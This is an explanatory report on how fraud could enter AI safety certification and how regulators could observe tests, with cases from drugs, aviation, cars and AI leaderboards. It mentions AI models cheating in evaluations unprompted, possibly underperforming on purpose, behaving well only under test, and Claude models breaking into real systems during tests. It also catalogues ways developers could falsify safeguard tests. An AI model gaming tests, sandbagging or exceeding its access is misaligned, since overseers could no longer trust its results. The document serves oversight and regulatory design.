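# Preventing Fraudulent Safety Experiments in AI Certification

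## How AI certification would work and where fraud could enter

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator approves it based on required experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for new types of aircraft. Since 2023, some legislators, academics and heads of AI companies have called for a similar system for the most advanced AI models. The company seeking approval (the applicant) would normally run the experiments on its own model and submit the results. It would have a reason to misreport them because it would gain from a quick approval.

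*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes an approval system for AI, begins with the disaster that led to the FDA's power over new drugs. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

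Approval regulation combines the power to require tests with the power to control release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a Harvard paper on whether drug-style approval would suit AI, defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as release. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report certain test results but gave nobody a veto over the model. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator can dictate how firms run their tests because it has a veto. The veto also tempts firms to falsify results, since a bad result can stop them from proceeding.

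As of December 2026, pre-release review is formally voluntary in the United States, and all five major American developers have agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Licensing exists only in bills and drafts, including a Senate text that would let the government block unsafe models, which Stan described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The checks on fraud are therefore also mostly proposals.

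### The certification process

*Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from the FAA. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would oversee any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold no model had reached at the time. Before training, the applicant would describe the design, predict the model's capabilities at intermediate points in training, show its safety and security measures, and wait for authorisation.

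During the several months of training, the regulator and the applicant write the documents that govern the rest of the certification process. The certification basis, written mainly by the regulator, lists the requirements the model must meet. Such requirements can be very exact. One aircraft rule, for example, requires the power supply of each emergency lighting unit to last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators also add requirements for unusual aircraft designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of these. The certification plan, written mainly by the applicant, sets out which experiments and methods the applicant will use to show that the model meets each requirement, and by what dates.

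The report recommends that every requirement have a test with high sensitivity and high specificity. A sensitive test passes models that meet the requirement, and a specific test fails models that do not. Poor specificity endangers the public by letting deficient models pass. Poor sensitivity can also encourage fraud, because an applicant whose sound model keeps failing has a motive to cheat.

After training, the applicant runs the planned experiments, a step called data generation. In the next step, substantiation, it argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. This is easy when the requirement is a benchmark score, but an abstract requirement may need a tree of smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In the last step, verification, the regulator checks the data and arguments with full access to the model's internals, so that it can repeat any experiment the applicant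 could run. Similarly, FAA pilots fly new aircraft to check the manufacturer's flight data.

If the regulator cannot verify a requirement, it may ask for more evidence or decide that the model fails. If the model fails, the applicant must change it, which means repeating a large part of the tests, or accept a more limited release. Repeating tests is a serious setback in an industry where, according to the report, newer models overtake the leading ones every year. Approval comes with conditions on use, and the regulator continues to inspect the company and collect incident reports after release.

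An applicant could commit fraud by skewing its early predictions, leaving contrary results out of its argument, or submitting a different model for verification than the one it plans to release. Data generation is the step most vulnerable to fraud, because the applicant does it alone unless someone arranges otherwise, and because substantiation and verification both start from the data.

### An invented requirement and its test

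An experiment on a model is any test whose result the applicant submits as evidence of safety. Usually someone gives the model a set of inputs, or a task in a closed environment, records what it does, and scores the record by a fixed rule. A benchmark is a standard list of questions with a scoring method. In a red-team exercise, people try to make the model misbehave.

A hypothetical requirement might be that a model, with the safeguards it will have at release, gives usable help for at most 1 percent of requests for help breaking into other people's computer systems. The certification plan tests this with one experiment, the hacking-help test. Security specialists write 1,000 requests. Half are plain, and half use jailbreaks, which are wording tricks that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The applicant gives each request to the model once, and two specialists mark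 each reply as usable help or not. The model passes if ten or fewer replies are marked as usable help.

Testers use the jailbreaks for elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A low score proves very little if the jailbreaks are weak. *Certified Safe* recommends that testers use the methods users will have after release. For example, if customers will be able to train the model further, testers should try that too.

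By default, the regulator receives a score, a description of the method and perhaps the logs. The applicant controls the requests, the computers and the specialists.

### Fraud, error and optimistic judgement

The hacking-help test can give a wrong result even when the applicant runs it honestly. Models' replies are partly random, so a model may refuse a request once and help with the same request the next time. Suppose each reply is independent of the others. A model whose true rate of helpful replies is 1.2 percent, which is over the limit, will still pass about one time in three. A model with a true rate of 0.8 percent, which should pass, will fail nearly one time in five. Carpenter and Ezell mention that honest tests can also mislead because the training data included the test questions, or because the model learned to behave well in tests but not in use. In each case the result is an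 honest error, because the applicant believes it.

Optimistic judgement can affect results without any false data if the plan leaves room for choice. The specialists may mark a vague but suggestive reply as unhelpful, or the applicant may pick jailbreaks that were current a year ago. The applicant describes these choices truthfully and thinks they are fair. A regulator may well disagree because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, it probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would.

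A submission is fraudulent only if the applicant knows that it misstates what happened or hides something the plan required the applicant to report. For example, the applicant might have run the test five times and submitted only the one pass, or changed the number of helpful replies from 14 to 8.

In practice the categories overlap. An applicant that rechecks every failure but never a pass will turn honest errors into a bias in its own favour without lying. Intent is also hard to infer from a result. If the applicant reports 8 helpful replies and the regulator repeats the test and counts 14, the gap is little evidence of fraud, because two honest runs of the same model can easily differ by that much. A count of 60 would be much harder to explain by chance, though even then somebody may simply have used the wrong settings. *Certified Safe* mentions the issue only briefly, remarking that false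 results "may also happen organically". But the distinction affects the choice of remedy. A stricter plan leaves less room for optimistic judgements, and a larger number of requests reduces random error, but neither does much to stop an applicant that is willing to alter the record.

### Four remedies and a "blurry" grade

*Certified Safe* says an applicant might commit fraud to make approval faster or more likely, and it describes three situations where this could happen: the model is unsafe, an experiment produced an unpleasant result that the applicant would rather not report, or the applicant wants overwhelming evidence to speed up approval. In the third situation, even a company with a safe model might cheat. The report cites the precedent of Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass laboratory emissions tests.

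Companies also have a reason to stay honest. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug firms want to look good to the FDA because their profits depend on a stream of future approvals. *Certified Safe* applies this argument to AI. A company that the regulator had punished could face slower approvals while its rivals moved ahead, so the report concludes that only extraordinary circumstances would tempt firms to evade the rules. But it also warns that the incentives to evade may be strong as companies approach "immensely valuable AI". A regulator of the most advanced models would expect to work in those extraordinary circumstances.

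The report proposes that the board in charge of an application decide which experiments the regulator observes and how closely. Observers might help design, set up and run the experiments. The regulator could also repeat a representative sample, a practice the report attributes to the FAA, since repeating every experiment would often be infeasible. Because deception may be harder to detect or less well understood in AI than in older industries, the regulator should consider not telling the applicant which experiments it has chosen. Over time, it might also develop its own private experiments so that it does not depend entirely on tests that applicants devised.

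To check the hacking-help test, the regulator could send an official to watch the specialists mark the replies, or rerun the test on its own computers without telling the applicant beforehand. It could also give the model a few hundred requests that the applicant had never seen.

*Certified Safe* grades each obstacle to AI certification as shallow, deep or blurry. A shallow problem is no serious barrier, a deep one needs much more work before the system can succeed, and a blurry one could turn out either way on present knowledge. The report rates fraudulent experiments blurry. One concern is that experiments on models may not be concrete, well understood and physically observable, as drug trials and test flights are. However, the regulator would follow many experiments from beginning to end and could repeat a random or secret sample. The report adds that certification might survive a few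 false results, especially once the regulator has private experiments.

That last point holds for random error, which affects important and unimportant tests alike. But a dishonest applicant will falsify the result that would block its approval. Since the model must meet every requirement in the certification basis, falsifying one result can be enough to gain approval. Close involvement and secret samples are the remedies already proposed. The report has no evidence on how often they would catch a falsified AI experiment, so "blurry" seems about right and may slightly understate the problem.

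### What drug regulators can see

Carpenter and Ezell discuss more fully the worry that experiments on models are hard to observe. They list the conditions that let approval regulation work for medicines, such as a clearly defined product, a manageable number of known firms and established ways to measure risk. Another is that people outside the firm can see that a test is taking place. A drug trial is hard to hide because the company must register the compound with the FDA before studying it in the United States, hospitals and clinics take part, and outside scientists and statisticians routinely advise on the design and analysis. The regulator follows the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though in less detail.

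An observer can know that a test took place without knowing what it found. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft, lists the observability of results as a separate condition, which depends on agreed rules for recording results, combining them and drawing statistical conclusions. Without such rules, someone could know that an applicant had run the hacking-help test but have no agreed way to tell whether the specialists had marked the replies correctly.

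The formal models of approval that economists and political scientists build largely assume that the regulator can see a firm's experiments. In a 2007 model by Carpenter and Michael Ting, the firm starts with a more precise estimate of its product's quality than the regulator has, but everybody sees every experiment, so the firm can conceal its beliefs but cannot hide or invent a test. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge exceptions, such as when a drug company can see parts of its late-stage trial records that the regulator cannot, but they think this assumption captures most of how drug approval works. It may not hold as well for AI. One finding from this literature is that a demanding regulator leads firms to test more than they otherwise would, but the extra testing protects the public only if firms report it honestly, which the models assume.

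An applicant could run the hacking-help test overnight on its own computers without anyone outside knowing that it had done so, or how many times. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers are reluctant to share information about their models, that their documentation is inconsistent and incomplete, and that some internal testing may leave no detailed record. They describe several ways in which a regulator could end up deciding with incomplete information. It might see the company but not all of its tests, or know the original model but never see a modified version. It might even observe every test and still miss a dangerous behaviour that the tests were not built to find, though that would be error rather than fraud. AI developers face no equivalent of bank supervision, for which, Carpenter and Ezell note, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

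Approval regulation might still work for AI, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Drug trials are visible partly because of legal requirements, and a law could likewise require AI developers to register each safety experiment before running it. But registration would not make developers finish the experiments. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies of those drugs, but five years later, with the drugs already on sale, they had fulfilled 26 of the commitments.

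## The ways a safety experiment can be falsified

An applicant can falsify a safety experiment while choosing or preparing the model, setting up or running the test, scoring the replies, or writing the report. Each kind of falsification leaves different evidence, so a check that exposes one kind may miss another.

Whether a falsified score is too low or too high depends on the test. A dangerous-capability test measures how much harm a model could do, for example how much of a cyberattack it can carry out alone, so an applicant falsifies it by producing a score that is too low. The falsified score is too high in a safeguard test, which measures how well the protections around a model hold. The hacking-help test is a safeguard test, and its score here is the share of requests for which the model withholds usable help.

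A dishonest applicant can falsify a safety experiment by testing the model half-heartedly. A tester who gives a model poor tools will find few dangerous capabilities, and a tester who uses weak jailbreaks will find few ways past the safeguards. In contrast, a developer that wants a high score on a commercial benchmark has every reason to try hard. Most of the evidence of AI developers gaming tests comes from commercial benchmarks, so it provides little information about half-hearted testing, which may be the easiest way to cheat in a safety test.

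### Six kinds of falsification

The crudest method is to invent results, as the American laboratory Industrial Bio-Test did with animal studies in the 1970s. An applicant might never run the hacking-help test, or might run it and report fewer helpful replies than it counted. A real run produces 1,000 replies, two sets of marks and computer logs. If the regulator asks for all of these instead of only the score, the applicant has to forge a consistent set of records rather than one number, although a language model could write a thousand convincing refusals in minutes. Repeating the test would probably expose an invented pass for a very unsafe model. It would not reveal small alterations, because scores vary randomly between runs, so the regulator would have to find those in the records.

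A score can be false even if the applicant did nothing to falsify it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models sometimes cheated in its evaluations without being prompted to.

An applicant can also get a false pass from true results by running a test repeatedly and reporting only the best run. The slightly unsafe model that passes a single hacking-help test about one time in three has a nearly nine in ten chance (1 − (2/3)^5) of passing at least once in five runs. Repeated runs help a clearly unsafe model much less. At a true rate of 2 percent, a model has about a 1 percent chance of passing each run, and only about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in 50 runs. The applicant can improve its odds by changing something between runs, such as the settings or the model version.

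An applicant can falsify a safety experiment by running it several times and submitting only a favorable result. The submitted run is genuine, so inspecting its records will not reveal the fraud. Inspectors would need to look for the omitted runs, which used computing time and may have left logs. A regulator could require applicants to register every run in advance. It could also repeat the test itself, since a lucky result tends not to recur.

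Weakening the test doesn't require false data either. The applicant can deliberately choose old jailbreaks and lenient markers, as an optimistic applicant does in good faith. It might also cut the model's replies short, or drop 40 requests as ambiguous after seeing how the model answered them. Some of these tricks are easy to trace. Dropped requests leave the total below the number in the certification plan, and somebody else can mark the stored replies again to check for leniency. Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the record contains only what the testers tried. A regulator that repeats the test with the applicant's jailbreaks will get the same result, so it needs to bring its own, or to have somebody present who knows enough to object while the applicant is designing the test.

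An applicant that knows the test questions can train the model on them. If it trains the model to refuse those 1,000 requests, the model may pass and still help users who word their requests differently. For a dangerous-capability test, the applicant would train the model to give wrong answers. Repeating either test with the same questions only reproduces the false result. A regulator could look for evidence in the training data. It could also use a private test set to measure any gap between the model's scores on the old questions and on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

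In model substitution, the applicant tests one model and submits or releases another. Some makers of generic drugs did the equivalent in the 1980s by sending the brand-name product for testing instead of their own. The records can be perfect because the tested model did pass, so the regulator would have to compare that model with the released one. *Certified Safe* rates model substitution as a deep problem, a worse rating than the "blurry" it gives fraudulent experiments.

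The applicant may also describe its method falsely. For example, it might claim to have tested the model in the form customers will get, when it had added a filter that blocks suspicious replies. The claim will conflict with the applicant's internal records, and another team that follows the description may well get a different result. An observer might notice the filter during the test, and an inspector could later compare the internal records with the submission. Such a comparison might have exposed much of what happened at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu.

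### Daihatsu's crash tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, cheated in certification tests over a 34-year period. Carmakers in Japan need government approval for each new type of vehicle. They run some of the required tests in front of an official examiner and others alone, whose results they report.

In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted tampering with side-collision tests of four models for overseas markets. Testers had cut notches into the back of the front doors' plastic lining so that it would not break into sharp edges. The cars on sale did not have these notches. The admission covered 88,000 cars, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. In May the company also admitted that it had never run the required test of a pole hitting the driver's side of two hybrid models. It had no time and no spare car, so it submitted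 the result of an in-house test on the passenger side.

Daihatsu appointed two lawyers and a former transport-ministry official to investigate. They interviewed 147 people, searched the electronic files of 37 and surveyed nearly 3,700 staff. Their summary report, *調査報告書（概要版）* (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023), lists 174 further irregularities: 143 false statements in documents, 28 cases of tampering with vehicles or equipment and 3 cases of manipulating the original data. The oldest dated from 1989, and the number rose from 2014 onwards. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that the scandal involved 64 models and 3 engines, and that the new irregularities fell within 25 categories of test.

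In many of the cases, staff falsified data to get around a missing part or a missing test. In 2014 and 2015, the electronic unit that fires the side airbags was not ready in time for some collision tests, so testers set the airbags off with a timer and submitted the data anyway. For a headrest test, staff had results only for the passenger seat and made up figures for the driver's seat, because they thought the two would perform much the same. In speedometer tests, staff had no record of having used the required tyre pressure and no time to repeat the test, so they wrote in the required figure.

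Some of the lies hid nothing dangerous. In pedestrian-protection tests of the Copen, the impact speed was above the permitted range, which made the tests harder to pass. The car did well enough anyway, but a tester recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the difference to the examiners.

In November 1998, an examiner attended Daihatsu's frontal crash test of a small truck without airbags, but this did not prevent fraud. The dummy's head could strike part of the cabin and give an abnormal reading, which might have failed a truck that was in fact safe enough. A tester therefore prepared head-acceleration data from a rehearsal. After the official test, the tester replaced the real data in the measuring system with the rehearsal data, which the examiner then received.

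Kaiami and colleagues traced the fraud mainly to compressed development schedules. Daihatsu saw fast development as its advantage over other carmakers, and its schedules left no room for problems. They were hard to extend because a delay would push back the sales date. Design work tended to run late, which left less time for the certification tests at the end. Crash testers also had few cars to work with, since each test destroys one and the company wanted to save money. Other departments took it for granted that every car would pass. In 2019 and 2020, staff warned a meeting attended by top management that the schedule was too short to build every design change into the test cars, and the company added two weeks.

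Cheating was also easy because, from 2013, the same department ran many of the crash tests, wrote the internal reports and prepared the documents for the government, and nobody was responsible for checking the documents against the reports. Some staff did not know the rules well and assumed that technically equivalent data were also legally acceptable. These cases are close to the line between fraud and optimistic judgement.

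The investigators found no sign that senior managers had ordered or tolerated the fraud. With a few exceptions, it went no higher than the group leaders who ran the daily work. The investigators described those involved as ordinary employees in a desperate position, and put most of the blame on executives who had pushed for speed without guarding against cheating. This weakens the argument that a company will stay honest to protect its standing with the regulator, because a tester who is about to miss a deadline worries more about the deadline than about the company's future applications.

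The cars appear to have been mostly sound, though Kaiami and colleagues left Daihatsu to check this. According to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), a notice from Japan's transport ministry, the company examined 142 irregularities in Japanese approvals and found a possible breach of the standards in only one. Toyota reported that the doors of two models might not unlock properly after a side collision, but it knew of no accidents. An outside testing firm, TÜV Rheinland Japan, confirmed Daihatsu's checks of the other cases.

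Daihatsu is therefore the closest precedent for an applicant that has a safe product and cheats to save time. AI developers could come under the same pressure. *Certified Safe* proposes running the main tests after training, so delays in training would leave less time for them. But the hacking-help test doesn't destroy what it tests, so an AI company would seldom run out of things to test and have to invent a result. It could, however, easily run the same test dozens of times and keep the best result.

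### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

In the best-documented AI case, a company tested one model and released another. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to rank the models. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high ranking for one of them, Maverick. According to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, Meta disclosed in fine print that the ranked version was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. The version that the public could download later ranked 32nd, as Tsai noted in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, and AINews reported that it came below older rivals such as GPT-4o.

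This may not have been fraud. LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. A certification plan could remove this doubt with one sentence requiring the applicant to test the exact model it intends to release.

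People at Meta have since described the results differently. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in a podcast interview excerpted by Willison that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could come near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

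A company can keep test questions out of its training data and still choose a different model for each test, so that no single model earned all the published scores. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, concluded that Meta had tuned particular models for prominent benchmarks and released others. An applicant for certification could similarly use an unusually cautious version to pass the safeguard tests and an unusually weak one to pass the dangerous-capability tests, then release neither.

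### What a developer gains by choosing the best variant

Meta had also privately tested many versions on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data on two million head-to-head comparisons and 243 models. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in random comparisons they collected from January to March 2025. They found 16 more Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, which brought the company's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on Chatbot Arena.

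The best of several scores is biased upwards even when the variants are equally good, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and is therefore partly luck. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9σ.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, reporting about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures cannot both come from the same spread of scores, because testing more variants should increase the gain. Under the bell-curve assumption, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a σ of about 65, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a σ of about 27.

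LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It calculated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap was statistical noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a developer that can choose which score to publish will benefit from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

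LMArena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree partly because they define the gain from testing several variants differently. LMArena counts only the part of a score that comes from luck, and does not object to a developer identifying and releasing a variant that is really better. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes real differences between variants. In certification, a fresh run of the test would bring a lucky variant's score back down, much as new votes do on the leaderboard. A variant that was really better at the test would keep its high score, and the regulator would still have to find out whether it was safer in use or merely suited to the test.

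A model can be trained to do well on a particular test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions like those Arena users ask. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show an equal gain on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but many certification tests would also be fixed lists of questions, so ArenaHard is a closer comparison for a regulator than the leaderboard is.

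Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena said it would continue to let developers test many variants and to publish results only for publicly available models. But it promised that if more than 10 variants had been tested privately at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Willison complained that LMArena had ignored the problem of developers picking their best score in its first response. The provisional label at least addresses the part of that problem due to luck.

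### Falsified safety results

The Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena disputes concern scores that companies use for marketing. As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI developer falsifying a safety test result.

In the nearest case, a company openly exempted itself from its own rule. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a policy against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and explained that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit. One such score does not prove falsification, but a regulator that kept seeing them would have reason to look more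 closely.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers have been honest. Few outsiders have had enough access to catch a falsified safety test. Developers have also had less reason to falsify one, because a company that dislikes the result of a voluntary test can usually release the model anyway, as xAI did.

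## Observing experiments as they are designed and run

Outsiders would be more likely to catch a falsified safety test if they were present when the company designed and ran it. Observation means that the regulator is present at either stage, in person or through records. Aviation has the most developed system of observation, but aviation, toxicology and building materials have all had cases in which the results were misleading even though an official or an outside laboratory was closely involved.

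### How the FAA follows an aircraft test

Under FAA Order 8110.4C, the agency's manual for certifying new types of aircraft, the applicant first writes a test plan. For the rule that emergency lights must keep working for ten minutes, the plan would describe the power unit, the instruments, the procedure and the result that counts as a pass. An FAA engineer approves the plan before the test, so the applicant cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the result.

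Next, the applicant and the FAA check that the test article, the object under test, matches its design. The applicant inspects the article and signs a statement that it conforms to the drawings. An FAA inspector then compares the article and the test set-up with the same drawings and records any differences, and an engineer decides whether they could affect the result. Federal regulations forbid the applicant to change the article between its own inspection and the FAA's test unless the FAA agrees. An inspection like this might have revealed the notches that Daihatsu's testers cut into door linings.

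During the test, a witness checks that the staff follow the approved procedure and records any departure from it, though the FAA does not witness every test. Afterwards the applicant writes a report, and an FAA engineer compares it with the plan and the data before accepting it as evidence. For flight tests, the FAA expects the applicant to fly the aircraft first and requires a signed report of the results before its own pilots take over.

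The FAA has never had enough staff to do all this itself, and federal law allows it to delegate. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, to inspect articles, witness tests and approve data on its behalf. In 2009 it began delegating to Boeing as an organisation. Boeing then chose which of its employees would act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers.

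### The Boeing 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor wrongly showed that the plane's nose was too high. This triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far at each activation. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known. By November 2016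 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The majority staff of the House transportation committee published a longer account in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The staff found that Boeing never gave the FAA this result, and that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of it and did not report it either. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

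In 2019, a panel of international aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed tests were adequate. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the more senior of the two.

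The FAA lacked the information it needed to decide which tests to demand, and what some of its staff knew did not reach the colleagues who needed it. None of this required Boeing to fake a test in front of a witness. An observer of AI experiments would have the same difficulty deciding which tests to demand if the applicant showed it the planned tests but not the internal results that made those tests look inadequate.

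*Certified Safe* defends the FAA's process as remarkably successful, because American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the flights. The record is still impressive for a system that relies so heavily on manufacturers' employees. Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees whom companies choose and prohibiting managers from interfering with their work.

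### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

Hiring an outside laboratory does not solve the problem either. Industrial Bio-Test, which fabricated results in the 1970s, was a contractor that tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for the companies that wanted to sell them. It reportedly ran more than a third of all toxicology tests in the United States.

Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, became suspicious of one of the laboratory's rat studies in 1976 and went to see the original records. Investigators found that staff had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it and had reported examinations that never took place. The records also used the abbreviation "TBD" for "too badly decomposed". The FDA later audited 867 of the laboratory's studies and found 618, or 71 percent, invalid because the data did not match what the laboratory had done. A jury convicted three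 former managers in 1983.

Regulators had accepted these studies for years because they read only the finished reports. In December 1978 the FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice to let an inspector reconstruct a study from its records. Under the rules, each study must have one named scientist in charge and a written protocol approved in advance. Staff must record raw data promptly and permanently. If they correct an entry, they must leave the original legible and give the reason, the date and their name.

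The rules also require a quality assurance unit, whose members cannot work on the studies they check. The unit inspects each study while it is under way and compares the final report with the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule of every study in the laboratory, with its starting date and current status, so that the laboratory cannot hide a study whose results are bad. FDA inspectors may examine the laboratory and its records, and the agency will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection.

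Good laboratory practice would be fairly easy to adapt to AI, where computers already record most of what happens in an experiment. But it only shows whether a study followed its protocol, so a poorly designed study can still comply fully. For example, an applicant could test its model with weak jailbreaks and keep complete records of the tests.

### The Grenfell cladding tests

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

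One of them, Celotex, wanted to sell its insulation for tall buildings. In early 2014 a wall containing the insulation failed a large-scale fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a formerly state-owned test house. For a second test that May, the wall also contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical positions, and it passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers and that BRE had been complicit. It criticised BRE more broadly for poor reporting and for accommodating existing customers at the expense of scientific rigour.

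Celotex's second test really took place, and the test house's staff were in the building. A conformity inspection, comparing the wall with the drawings piece by piece, should have revealed the extra boards, but only if the inspector was willing to record them. In AI, the equivalent of the extra boards would be an undeclared filter in the hacking-help test.

Arconic, which made Grenfell Tower's cladding panels, hid a bad test result. In 2004 it had the panels tested in two forms, one riveted flat to the wall and the other folded into a hanging "cassette". The cassette burned so fiercely that the laboratory had to stop the test. Arconic did not give this result to the British body that later certified the panels, and the certificate covered both forms, including the cassettes used on the tower. The inquiry into the fire recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full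 testing history of any product they want certified. The same rule would suit AI models, which are much cheaper to test repeatedly.

### What to check at the design stage

An observer should begin with the threat the experiment is meant to address, because a test can be honest and still measure the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to list and defend the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts should review the list. One assumption is that the testers have considered every important way the model could cause harm. Another is that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy task, the simpler or safer task that testers use in its place. If a model can break into a computer network by a route the testers did not think of, its failure on their exercise is little evidence that it can't break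 in.

The hacking-help test has this kind of weakness because it sends each request once, while real users can build up to a harmful request over several messages. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned that a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. An observer who knew this could insist on longer conversations before the applicant had any results to protect.

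The observer should also have the pass mark, the rules for marking doubtful replies and the elicitation budget fixed in writing. The elicitation budget covers how many attempts the testers get at each task, how much computing they may use, which tools the model has and whether they may train it further. Without a minimum budget, an applicant can keep a dangerous-capability score low by giving up early. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers may need more access than users will have, such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to train it further. Even if an observer makes sure that the testers try hard, they may not elicit everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet justify assuming full elicitation for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, since it could deliberately underperform.

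### What to check at set-up

Just before the run, the observer checks that the model and its setup match the plan. The model needs an identifier that the applicant cannot quietly reuse for another version, such as a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the model's files that changes if the files change in any way. The observer should also record which safeguards are on and compare them with those planned for release. The hacking-help test needs exactly the safeguards that customers will get, though a test of the model's underlying capabilities may need them off.

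A developer can be wrong about its own set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four tests. An observer with a short checklist could have checked for this by trying to load a web page from the test computer. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

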